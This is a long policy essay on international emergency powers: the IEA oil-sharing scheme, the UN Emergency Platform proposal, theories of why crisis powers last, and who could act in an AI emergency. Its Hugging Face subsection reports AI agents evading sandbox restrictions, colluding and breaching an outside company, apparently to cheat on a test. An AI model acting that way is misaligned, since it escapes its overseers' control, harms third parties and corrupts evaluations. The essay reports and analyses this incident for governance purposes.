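2. The scheme applies if the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut is 10%.
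3. The IEA's Secretariat consults oil companies and makes a finding on whether the loss has reached the threshold.
4. A committee of member states meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of that report.
5. Unless the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop, limit or postpone the measures, they take effect, and members have 15 days to carry them out.

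The members therefore have at most eight days to stop the scheme, and it goes ahead unless they agree to stop it. In most international organisations, including the UN Security Council, a measure does not go ahead if the members cannot agree on it.

Stopping the scheme is deliberately hard. Each member has three general votes plus extra votes based on its oil consumption. In 2018 the 29 members had 187 votes, of which the United States had 45. Stopping the scheme required 60% of all votes and the general votes of at least 22 countries. So the United States could not stop it alone, and any eight countries could keep it going.

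The treaty also lets members act when the Secretariat is too cautious. Any member can ask for a finding, and if none comes within 72 hours, it can take its case to the committee and then to the Board, which can activate the scheme by an ordinary majority. WHO had no comparable procedure when it delayed over Ebola in 2014. The measures end the same way they start. They lapse once the Secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, unless a special majority votes to keep them.

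This leaves the Secretariat with little room to exceed its powers. It decides a question of fact, and the treaty fixes what follows. The Board must agree unanimously to any emergency measure that the treaty does not mention. The IEA also has no oil of its own, so it depends on national law. New Zealand, for example, passed the *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* to give its government the powers to carry out the agreement.

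### A worked example

Suppose the group has only two members, each normally using 10 million barrels a day. Country A produces half of its oil and imports the rest, while Country B imports all of it. An embargo on B cuts its supply by 2 million barrels a day. The group has lost supply equal to 10% of its normal consumption, which is above the 7% threshold but below 12%.

| Million barrels a day | Country A | Country B |
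|---|---|---|
| Supply after the embargo | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Permitted consumption (7% less than normal) | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Oil it must draw from reserves | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Supply it is entitled to | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Transfer | gives 0.9 | receives 0.9 |

The two countries are allowed to consume a total of 18.6 million barrels a day but have only 18 million, so they must draw 0.6 million from reserves. They divide this in proportion to their required reserves, which depend on imports. B imports twice as much as A, so it draws twice as much. Each country's entitlement is its permitted consumption minus its share of the drawdown, and A must pass on any oil it has above its entitlement.

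Without the scheme, B would have lost a fifth of its oil and A none, but under it both cut consumption by 7%. An exporter therefore gains much less by singling out one country, as the Arab producers had done with the Netherlands.

A separate trigger protects a single country when the group's loss is too small to set off the group-wide one. If B had lost only 1 million barrels a day, the group would have lost 5%. B would have had to absorb the first 0.7 million itself, and A would have supplied the other 0.3 million.

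### Releasing stocks instead

The members have never activated the scheme for the whole group. The Iranian revolution cut supplies by less than 7% in 1979, but the price of oil more than doubled as companies and governments rushed to build up stocks. Sweden asked for help under the single-country trigger but did not get it. In 1984 the Board agreed that members could release stocks together in smaller disruptions. A coordinated release puts more oil on the market and lets buyers compete for it, so no country has to give up oil to another.

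By March 2026 the members had done this six times, according to the IEA (2026):

| Year | Disruption | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through lower consumption |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 (twice) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 182.7 million barrels in total |
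| 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply* (2026) reports that the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously on 11 March to release strategic oil stocks. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that Japan would act first "rather than wait for formal IEA approval". According to Marine Link, an EU diplomat told reporters that the pressure for a release came mainly from Washington.

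Each government then released its share under its own plan, and some were slow. Spain had released 3.7 million of its promised 11.5 million barrels by mid-October, according to The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026). President Trump threatened to ban diesel exports unless European governments released more. On 2 October the G7 promised up to 100 million barrels, but EU governments saw this as the remainder of their March pledge (Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*). In November the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that members had released 349 million barrels and expected to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, almost a year after the decision.

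The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said within days that the release had calmed the market, but the evidence is mixed. ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) reported a price of about $102 a barrel on 16 March, below its peak a week earlier but around $10 higher than on the day of the announcement. The price might have risen further without the release, but stocks could not replace all the missing oil.

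This history suggests that the 1974 trigger measures the wrong thing. It is based on the amount of oil lost, while governments worry at least as much about prices, which can jump when people expect a shortage. But a badly chosen threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The loss in 2026 was plausibly large enough to meet the single-country trigger for Japan, which relies heavily on Middle Eastern oil, and members still chose a release. They seem to prefer to control how much they give up, and few governments want to impose a 7% cut in fuel consumption on their voters.

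The agreement has still been useful, because it requires members to hold stocks at all times, and without those stocks they would have had little to release. In March 2026 members had over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and companies held another 600 million under government orders. But the looser method has no binding shares or 15-day deadline, and it leaves members free to put pressure on one another. The sharing scheme was supposed to prevent conduct like the American threat to withhold diesel from its partners.

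### The Emergency Platform

In September 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform", a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts to respond to global crises of any kind. A sufficiently large crisis would trigger it automatically.

Guterres's policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023) defines a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects in several sectors. It counts at least two so far this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the rise in living costs in 2022. It lists biological incidents, cyberattacks, events in outer space and "unforeseen risks" among possible future shocks.

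Guterres asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform. Before convening it, the Secretary-General would consult the Assembly's president, the relevant governments and agencies and, "as appropriate", the president of the Security Council. The decision would depend on how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and on whether existing arrangements could handle it, but the brief sets no numerical thresholds. The platform would run for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend.

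"Automatically" therefore meant mainly that the Secretary-General would not need a vote of the members. The IEA's Secretariat also acts before the members do, but it must first find a measurable loss of oil supply, and the members can then stop the measures. Under the 2023 proposal, members would receive regular reports but have no comparable procedure for reversing the Secretary-General's decision.

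The platform could seek commitments from participants and hold participants to them, but it could not give governments orders. Guterres had already set up a similar crisis group on food, energy and finance on his own initiative in April 2022, and the Assembly welcomed it a month later. He was now asking members to approve this kind of action in advance.

### The objections and the Pact for the Future

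Governments told Guterres they liked the general idea but asked what would activate the platform, who would belong to it and who would pay. They also wanted to avoid duplication, since WHO already declares health emergencies, the Security Council deals with threats to peace, and a UN office coordinates humanitarian relief. Guterres replied that the platform would support these bodies without taking over their work. But he also wanted agencies, including the international financial institutions, to report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response, which gave the agencies' governing bodies some reason to worry.

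The brief promised full respect for sovereignty. This answers the legal objection, since the platform could not compel anyone, but it does less to answer the political one. The commitments the platform might seek from participants included "a significant policy shift", and WHO's declarations show how much pressure a non-binding alarm can create.

Critics, including the German journalist Häring in *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, also objected to giving the decision to one official. His title overstates the power, because a declaration would not have suspended any rights or laws. But the criteria were so open that a Secretary-General could have applied them to almost any large crisis.

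Member states cut the proposal down in stages while negotiating the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration on reforming the UN. The third draft, which Häring quotes, included a request for the Secretary-General to present procedures for emergency platforms for members to consider. In the text adopted in September 2024, leaders requested only "approaches" to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States", guided by national ownership and consent. They specified that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, though it may have effects across several sectors. They also upheld the Secretary-General's role in convening states during crises, so Guterres kept the authority he already had.

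Some governments still thought the Pact as a whole went too far. Russia, joined by Belarus and Nicaragua, proposed an amendment on non-interference in internal affairs, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

### Little follow-up, and a crisis in Hormuz

The work under the new text has been mostly internal. The United Nations' progress page, *Action 54(a)*, reports that by mid-2025 officials had set up a task team and written a short paper on existing mechanisms. Consultations with governments were due at the end of that year. Guterres's 2026 *Secretary-General's remarks to the Informal Meeting of the General Assembly Plenary* list what the UN had achieved under the Pact but do not mention global shocks. Member states will review the Pact in 2028.

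By then the Hormuz closure fitted the definition well. It disrupted supplies of oil, gas and fertiliser, and Guterres warned in April that it could push tens of millions of people into poverty, according to UN News' *Hormuz crisis strangling global economy, Guterres warns, demanding solutions to end stalemate* (2026). In March he had appointed an envoy and created a task force to help essential trade through the strait. Dunya News' *UN sets up task force to safeguard Hormuz trade* reports that the task force then had to ask governments how it could operate.

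Guterres could do all this without new authority. An Emergency Platform might have brought the agencies together sooner, with staff chosen in advance, but it would hardly have reopened the strait, because that depended on the governments at war.

### Why governments accepted one and not the other

The oil scheme demanded far more of its members than the Emergency Platform would have, so governments cannot have rejected the platform simply because it was intrusive. The oil scheme was easier to accept because its members knew what they were agreeing to. Sixteen importers had just suffered the same kind of loss, and each could expect both to give help and to need it. They could also measure the loss in barrels and calculate their own share. Most other emergencies, including those involving AI, are harder to measure.

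The UN had 193 members with no such common interest. The platform's scope was open-ended, so a government could not tell whether it would receive help or come under pressure to change its policies. The oil scheme also had a powerful sponsor, the United States, while the platform had no comparable one. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The oil scheme's success was also limited, because the governments that agreed to automatic sharing have avoided it in every crisis since.

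A small club also leaves out many of the people who need help. Birol named the oil-importing developing countries of South and South-East Asia among those the 2026 shock hit hardest. Most are not IEA members, so they had no vote on the release and no right to a share of the oil.

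## Why some emergency powers lasted and others were withdrawn

The oil-importing countries agreed on emergency powers in advance and then avoided using them. Organisations that took new powers during a crisis, on a doubtful legal basis, have mostly kept them:

| Who acted | Power taken | Who bore the cost | Route to acceptance | Time to settlement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, SARS, 2003 | Alerts and travel warnings without governments' approval | China, Canada, Taiwan | Resolution, then binding regulations | 74 days from the first travel recommendations to the resolution, 26 months to the new text | Kept and made law |
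| WHO, influenza, 2009 | Pandemic alarm on the advice of unnamed experts | Governments with unused vaccine | Inquiries and a review | 16 months to naming the experts, about four years to new guidance | Kept, with more openness |
| UN General Assembly, Suez, 1956 | Creating a force and charging all members for it | Members that had to pay | Practice and a court opinion | Almost six years to the opinion, almost nine to the end of the voting dispute | Peacekeeping kept, but control returned to the Security Council |
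| Security Council, general laws, 2001 | Making law for every state | All states, especially weaker ones | Repetition and fading protest | 31 months to Resolution 1540, no formal settlement | Kept, mainly against terrorism |
| Security Council, sanctions lists, 2002 | Freezing people's assets anywhere, with no appeal | Listed people and organisations | Court judgments, then resolutions | Almost eight years to the Ombudsperson, over nine to a stronger one | Kept, with limits |
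| Euro governments and the Troika, 2010 | Rescue loans on intrusive terms | Citizens of borrowing countries | Treaty amendment and a court ruling | Ten months to the leaders' decision, three years until it took effect | Permanent fund, but the Troika's programmes have ended |
| European Central Bank, 2010 | Buying troubled governments' bonds | Borrowers that had to accept conditions | Court rulings | Five years from the first purchases to *Gauweiler* | Kept, with safeguards |
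| OPCW members, 2018 | Naming users of chemical weapons | Syria and its ally Russia | Majority vote, then use | Five months to a budget, over six years to Syria's acceptance | Kept, but Russia still objects |

None of these bodies lost its new power altogether. Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* covers six of the eight cases, all except Suez and the chemical weapons vote. It classes four as ratchets, in which an emergency power became permanent, and the other two, the sanctions lists and the influenza alarm, as rollbacks. In both rollbacks, the organisation kept the power but had to accept limits on its use.

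### Power

The simplest explanation is that powerful states keep the emergency powers that suit them. An international body needs at least their tacit consent to exceed its authority, so they are usually among those who benefit when it does. Afterwards, they can write the new power into formal rules or block its repeal.

This explanation fits the Security Council's general laws well. Despite the objections raised in 2004, any permanent member could have vetoed an attempt to undo Resolution 1373. The explanation also fits the euro rescue, where the lenders largely set the terms. It may even explain why WHO made concessions over influenza, since rich European governments were among those with unused vaccine.

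The sanctions lists are the best evidence against the idea that votes and vetoes decided which powers lasted. The Council adopted the general law and the worldwide version of the lists within four months of each other, in response to the same threat. According to E-International Relations, the same powerful states backed both. If votes and vetoes had decided the outcome, both should have survived unchanged.

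The comparison is not decisive, though, because EU judges could stop European governments, including two permanent members of the Council, from enforcing the lists. No court had comparable control over Resolution 1373, which required states to pass their own laws. Power can therefore explain both results if it includes the ability to withhold cooperation. That ability also explains how the Soviet Union got away with not paying for peacekeeping. The comparison does rule out the cruder claim that the strongest states always get what they want.

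In a review of Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), Vabulas (2020) asks whether lasting emergency powers are just another way for powerful states to control organisations. If so, weak states would be at the mercy of powerful ones when they are most vulnerable. But Vabulas also finds this somewhat reassuring, because an organisation that needs powerful backers can't easily become a runaway bureaucracy.

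### Precedent and inertia

New powers may also last because organisations can easily stretch international law and states struggle to reverse the change. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that states can seldom take an organisation to court, so they rarely get a clear ruling that it went too far. The organisation can then cite its first use of a power to justify the next. When judges do rule, they tend to defer to officials, who know more about the crisis, for fear of striking down an essential measure. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority to grant a power also make it hard to withdraw one.

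SARS is his main example of precedent, and the *Pringle* ruling on the euro rescue fund is his main example of judges deferring.

It also takes some work to keep a precedent accepted. In the collection by Heupel and colleagues, Monika Heupel describes how the committee that monitors Resolution 1540 made an unusual law look routine. The committee associated itself with established arms control bodies and put states that needed help in touch with organisations that could provide it. It asked for national reports, as UN human rights bodies do. It also involved academics and campaign groups in carrying out the resolution, including some who had disapproved of it.

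The committee was lenient too. Governments had six months to send their first reports, but the Council did not punish those that went years without reporting. A government that can ignore a duty without penalty has little reason to attack the body that imposed it. Heupel warns that states accepting one such resolution have not accepted that the Council may legislate whenever it likes.

When the Security Council cannot agree, its emergency measures continue unless they have an end date. Resolution 1373 had none, so its opponents would have needed a vote to end it. The peacekeepers' exemption from the International Criminal Court and the joint UN and OPCW investigation in Syria both had end dates, and both lapsed when the Council did not renew them. These are the clearest withdrawals in the Council's record since 2001.

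However, inertia does not explain why the Security Council limited its sanctions lists. The lists had no end date and any permanent member could have vetoed reforms, but the Council adopted reforms twice.

### The proportionality theory

In Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation, those who gained freedom of action from an emergency power want to make it permanent, while those who lost freedom of action want to end or limit it. Each side tries to persuade a wider audience. Because an international organisation depends on others to accept its authority, it has to make concessions if the critics convince that audience.

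Both sides argue about proportionality. The theory predicts that the outcome depends on three conditions:

- Necessity: people widely see the crisis as severe and continuing.
- Effect: there are clear signs that the measures work.
- Cost: the measures intrude deeply, especially on rights that nearly everyone recognises.

The first two conditions help those who want to keep the power, and the third helps their opponents. In this theory, these conditions matter more than who is speaking or how well they argue. This is a strength because a researcher can try to assess the conditions without knowing which side won. Otherwise the explanation would be circular, since the winning side's success would be attributed to its persuasiveness, and the only evidence of its persuasiveness would be that it won.

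The theory explains both Security Council cases. When the Council debated Resolution 1540 in 2004, fear of terrorism was still high, and the resolution interfered mainly with the rights of states. The dispute over the sanctions lists was fiercest between 2006 and 2012, when that fear had faded, and the lists denied individuals a fair hearing. The theory also fits WHO's two cases. SARS ended within months of WHO's alerts, which made the measures look effective. The 2009 influenza was mild for most people, so critics could call the alarm excessive.

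Vabulas suggests that the theory might just mean that small changes last and massive ones don't. This seems wrong for the Council. Making law for every state was a bigger change than freezing the assets of a few hundred people and organisations, yet the freezes were harder to sustain because they hurt identifiable people, who could go to court.

The Troika is the hardest case for the theory. Its terms cut deeply into social rights, the results in Greece were poor, and it faced opposition from the left in borrowing countries and the right in lending ones. Under the theory, one would expect a rollback, but Kreuder-Sonnen counts the rescue regime as a ratchet. He explains this by a combination of persuasion and institutional power, which brings back the explanation his theory was supposed to improve on.

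Suez also fits badly. The UN force was a mild measure and Egypt consented to it, so the General Assembly should have been able to defend its new power easily. Instead, control of peacekeeping went back to the Security Council. In the OPCW case, the majority had strong arguments and won the vote but never persuaded Russia.

Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that the theory does exceptionally well, both in single cases and across them, but this seems too generous even for his own six cases. Of the three explanations, the theory best explains why some powers met effective opposition, while inertia better explains why powers survive when opposition is weak. Both also need some account of power, because critics have to be able to impose consequences on the organisation as well as win the argument.

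### Limits of the evidence

Eight cases are too few to show much more than this, and some of them influenced others. In 2009 WHO used powers it had gained after SARS, and the Security Council's later laws built on Resolution 1373.

All eight are also cases in which an organisation expanded its powers, so they are weak evidence of how often crises have this effect. Vabulas calls for a full list that includes the crises in which an organisation could have acted and did not. In the 2021 collection, Kreuder-Sonnen and the political theorist Jonathan White give Europe's migration crisis of the mid-2010s and the first months of COVID-19 as examples in which cooperation suffered. In a line from the book that Vabulas quotes, Kreuder-Sonnen also acknowledges that the problem is less an excess of international authority than "a growing lack" of it.

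How many of the eight powers lasted depends on the definition of "lasted". If the organisation only has to still hold the power, all eight lasted and there is no difference to explain. If new limits count as a rollback, the powers WHO used during SARS and the European Central Bank's power to buy bonds were also partly rolled back. WHO's members told it to consult the governments it warned about, and judges approved the bank's bond purchases only with safeguards.

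Vabulas points out that a power may also last because it was a sensible reform. This explanation fits the SARS case quite well, since the plan to replace the old regulations came before the epidemic.

### What the public accepts

Most of this evidence concerns governments, judges and campaigners. Research on what ordinary people think of international emergency measures comes mainly from the European Union.

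The euro rescue was unpopular in both Germany and Greece. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, another contributor to the 2021 collection, cites a survey from early 2012 in which Germans opposed bailout payments by 61% to 28%. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms three years later. Koenig-Archibugi argues that each government followed public opinion, but only in its own country. His analysis of an earlier survey suggests that a package of loans and extra public spending would have had more support across the EU than any alternative, though not a majority. Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that matching policies to the polls is not enough for democracy. They argue that people also need open procedures and the chance to debate and organise opposition, which emergency decisions rarely allow.

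Public opinion was more favourable during COVID-19. Ganderson, Schelkle and Truchlewski (2023), in *Who is afraid of emergency politics*, surveyed people in 15 EU countries about how the EU and national governments had handled the pandemic. They found only limited concern about the features of emergency rule that scholars criticise. People who already disliked the EU were more critical, which suggests that opinions of the EU shaped opinions of its crisis management more than the reverse.

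*Emergency politics, mass sentiment and the EU during Covid* (Wang, Bojar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 583,631 English-language tweets from March to August 2020. It measured the tone of each tweet by counting positive and negative words, then looked for changes in the daily average around important EU decisions. The decisions made the tone more positive without making it more polarised. The gain was larger for decisions on health care, where the EU has little formal power. Twitter users therefore do not seem to have punished the EU for going beyond its usual role.

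These results are encouraging for organisations that act boldly, but they cover a favourable case. The pandemic hit all EU countries at roughly the same time, and much of what the EU did was to buy supplies and provide money. LSE's *Bypassing democracy or buying time for democracies* (2021) adds that Italy and Spain, the countries hit hardest at first, separated the health emergency, which needed a rapid response, from the economic crisis, which would need new budget tools later, from the start. Greece had no such extra time in 2015. People who tweet in English are also a poor sample of Europeans, and a better mood on Twitter does not show that people consent to a permanent power.

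Experiments could test more directly whether people mind when an organisation changes its rules in a crisis. Choi and Sommerer (2026), in *The Legitimacy of IO Resilience*, set out a test in four countries that they believe will be the first of its kind. They expect people to reward an organisation for revising its rules when a crisis comes from outside, but to prefer that it keep them when the crisis comes from within. In a related experiment, *Crises, Responses, and the Public Legitimacy of International Organizations*, people in Germany, South Korea and Türkiye answer questions about the International Monetary Fund. Its premise is that people have to judge an emergency measure before they can know its results.

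### Whether a permanent power needs separate approval

An emergency power can last even when it shouldn't. Kreuder-Sonnen separates three moral questions: whether the organisation was right to use the power, whether the power became permanent in a legitimate way, and whether the resulting organisation is legitimate.

Proportionality can justify using a power during an emergency, but not keeping it permanently, because it justifies a measure by a particular danger. Making the power permanent changes who may give orders to whom in future crises that nobody can yet describe. In a democracy, that decision belongs to the citizens, and officials who make it themselves are rewriting the rules that are supposed to bind them. Kreuder-Sonnen therefore argues that a permanent power needs its own democratic authorisation. He also gives the practical reason that nationalists can more easily attack organisations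 that people see as undemocratic.

This argument is convincing, though it leaves open how much democracy is enough. Governments adopted WHO's new regulations by vote, and not all of those governments were elected. But the states that WHO had warned about took part in the decision, and any member could opt out. The euro rescue fund is a mixed case. The Troika's terms are hard to defend, but every EU member state approved the treaty amendment that confirmed the fund. The case is weakest for the Security Council's general laws, because the Council has never asked the UN's other members to approve its power to make them.

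Markus Patberg, a political theorist writing in the same 2021 collection, considers three ways for EU citizens to regain control, and doubts that any would work well. They could adopt rules for emergencies in advance, but courts might not enforce them in the middle of a crisis. They could bring the new institutions under democratic control afterwards, or abolish the harmful parts, but both would usually require a treaty change, which citizens cannot start themselves and any government can block. When the EU planned a public conference on its future in 2020, member governments insisted that the conference would not count as a step towards treaty change.

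Kreuder-Sonnen and White are more hopeful about rules made in advance. They think a good emergency constitution would be designed to make court review effective and to stop temporary measures from becoming permanent institutions.

Defenders of organisations that exceed their powers reply that treaty systems are often deadlocked, so an organisation that waits for permission may never be able to act. SARS was spreading before WHO's members had finished negotiating new regulations. Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that emergency powers can be a welcome way out of such deadlock, and contrasts WHO's success in 2003 with its failure over Ebola in 2014. Vabulas adds that states create some organisations to provide a safety net in emergencies, as with the International Monetary Fund's lending.

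The reply justifies acting before members approve, but not keeping the power without ever asking them. WHO asked its members during the epidemic, and they approved most of its new role. Deadlock is not always a defect, because members may have bargained for a veto as protection when they joined. Members who cannot agree to grant a power will probably also be unable to agree to withdraw it if it proves to be a mistake.

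## Who could act in an AI emergency today

WHO could act against SARS before its members had agreed to it, because it already had a constitution, a staff and a network for detecting outbreaks. No international organisation has all three for advanced AI. When a group of AI agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, the first known case of its kind, the companies involved handled the response almost entirely on their own.

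### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find out how to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack.

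OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

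Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without yet knowing whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on 20 July, told the public on 21 July, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research prototype that had driven most of the attack. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

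Outsiders then learned mostly what OpenAI chose to show them. Three researchers working for METR spent six days at the company by invitation. OpenAI decided which dates they could study, excluded its own handling of the incident from their inquiry, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its findings and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices. METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

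Some governments had legal ways to get information. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and restrict or recall a model. But the Commission could use those powers only from 2 August, and the act largely exempts models that a company keeps for research.

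In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) named the outside experts it was working with but did not mention any government or international body. It may still have informed one, but no international body had a right to be told about the incident, question OpenAI's staff or order the company to stop.

### How the United States took two models offline

A month earlier, the American government had shown how fast a state can act against a developer on its own territory. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The licence requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for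 everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*). Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV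 Profit, 2026, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*).

The legal basis was doubtful. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models before release, but only if developers agreed (Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026)). The Commerce Department relied instead on export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. A national government had made something close to an authority leap, and customers in other countries lost access without any say in the decision.

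The episode is strong evidence that the state where a developer is based can stop it from offering a model, but much weaker evidence that the state will know when to do so. Officials had acted on a report from another company, which NDTV Profit, citing CNN, identifies as Amazon, and neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter. Such an order would also have been poorly suited to the situation in July. It could have disrupted work on OpenAI's prototype by excluding foreign employees, but American staff could have kept running the test.

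### What international bodies may do

Several international bodies deal with AI, and China has proposed another. Only the Security Council can give governments orders.

| Body | What it does, or would do | Limits in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the evidence on risks and benefits | No right to companies' data |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together to talk | Takes no binding decisions |
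| UN Security Council | Can bind every state if it finds a threat to peace | The United States and China each have a veto |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compares methods for testing models | No joint power to inspect or stop a model |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 | Would coordinate AI development and rules, and help poorer countries gain access | No announced power over developers |

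The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. In its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards are "unravelling" (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). The panel still depends on goodwill for inside information. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief, he could only encourage experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

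The national institutes have more technical skill, but the companies they test are far richer. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than the largest AI companies spend in a week.

The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for stronger rules on monitoring and disclosing incidents (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). China's ambassador wanted emergency response mechanisms, while the United States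 opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

The UN Security Council would have little trouble finding a legal basis for action, since it has already treated terrorism in general and an Ebola epidemic as threats to peace. It could therefore respond if, say, criminals used AI to attack hospitals in many countries, but it could not act against an American or Chinese developer whose government vetoed the action.

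Two newer initiatives rely on promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed under a White House accord of 29 September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary and involve only one government. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover incident disclosure and independent checks, both of which were left to developers' discretion in July.

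### Waiting for a crisis or acting before one

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules on AI may come only after a disaster. Their paper from the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, describes a deadlock in which the United States and China each want to win, other countries fear losing access to the technology, and companies hold most of the relevant information. A crisis could make inaction worse than cooperation, but only until attention moved elsewhere.

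They therefore want governments to prepare now. Diplomats would draft treaties that already include limits on unacceptable risks and that states could adopt quickly. National AI institutes would have formal duties in a crisis, and governments would define in advance what triggers their own emergency decisions. Engineers would build reliable ways to shut a model down, and rival states would set up private channels between officials and experts.

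In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, agrees that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. He points to the world wars, which produced the League of Nations and the UN. But he also cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that governments sometimes act quickly. He thinks writers on AI say too readily what "we" should do, when companies make the key technical decisions, states can coerce the companies, and both may lack a reason to work towards a common end.

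The Chatham House paper presents Chernobyl as a disaster that forced binding agreement, but the resulting conventions still let each state decide whether its own accident is worth reporting. A crisis can produce a treaty quickly and leave the main weakness in place. The paper, published in March, also said governments lacked the legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or compel disclosure. By June the United States had found a way to take models offline, but it still depended on companies for information.

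The advice to prepare is still sound. WHO's members could hardly have adopted complete new regulations by 2005 if they had started work only when SARS appeared.

Finland and Norway want to start building an institution before a larger crisis. Their joint call of 21 September 2026 had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 states and the European Commission. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain levels of capability. The call does not ask for a power to halt anything. It names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

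Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. He wants to leave the UN connection open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of it, according to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report. His caution is understandable, because in 2024 governments declined to give Guterres a standing power to convene them in a global crisis of any kind. They would more easily accept a power to convene them about AI alone, provided they could agree on how to measure the thresholds.

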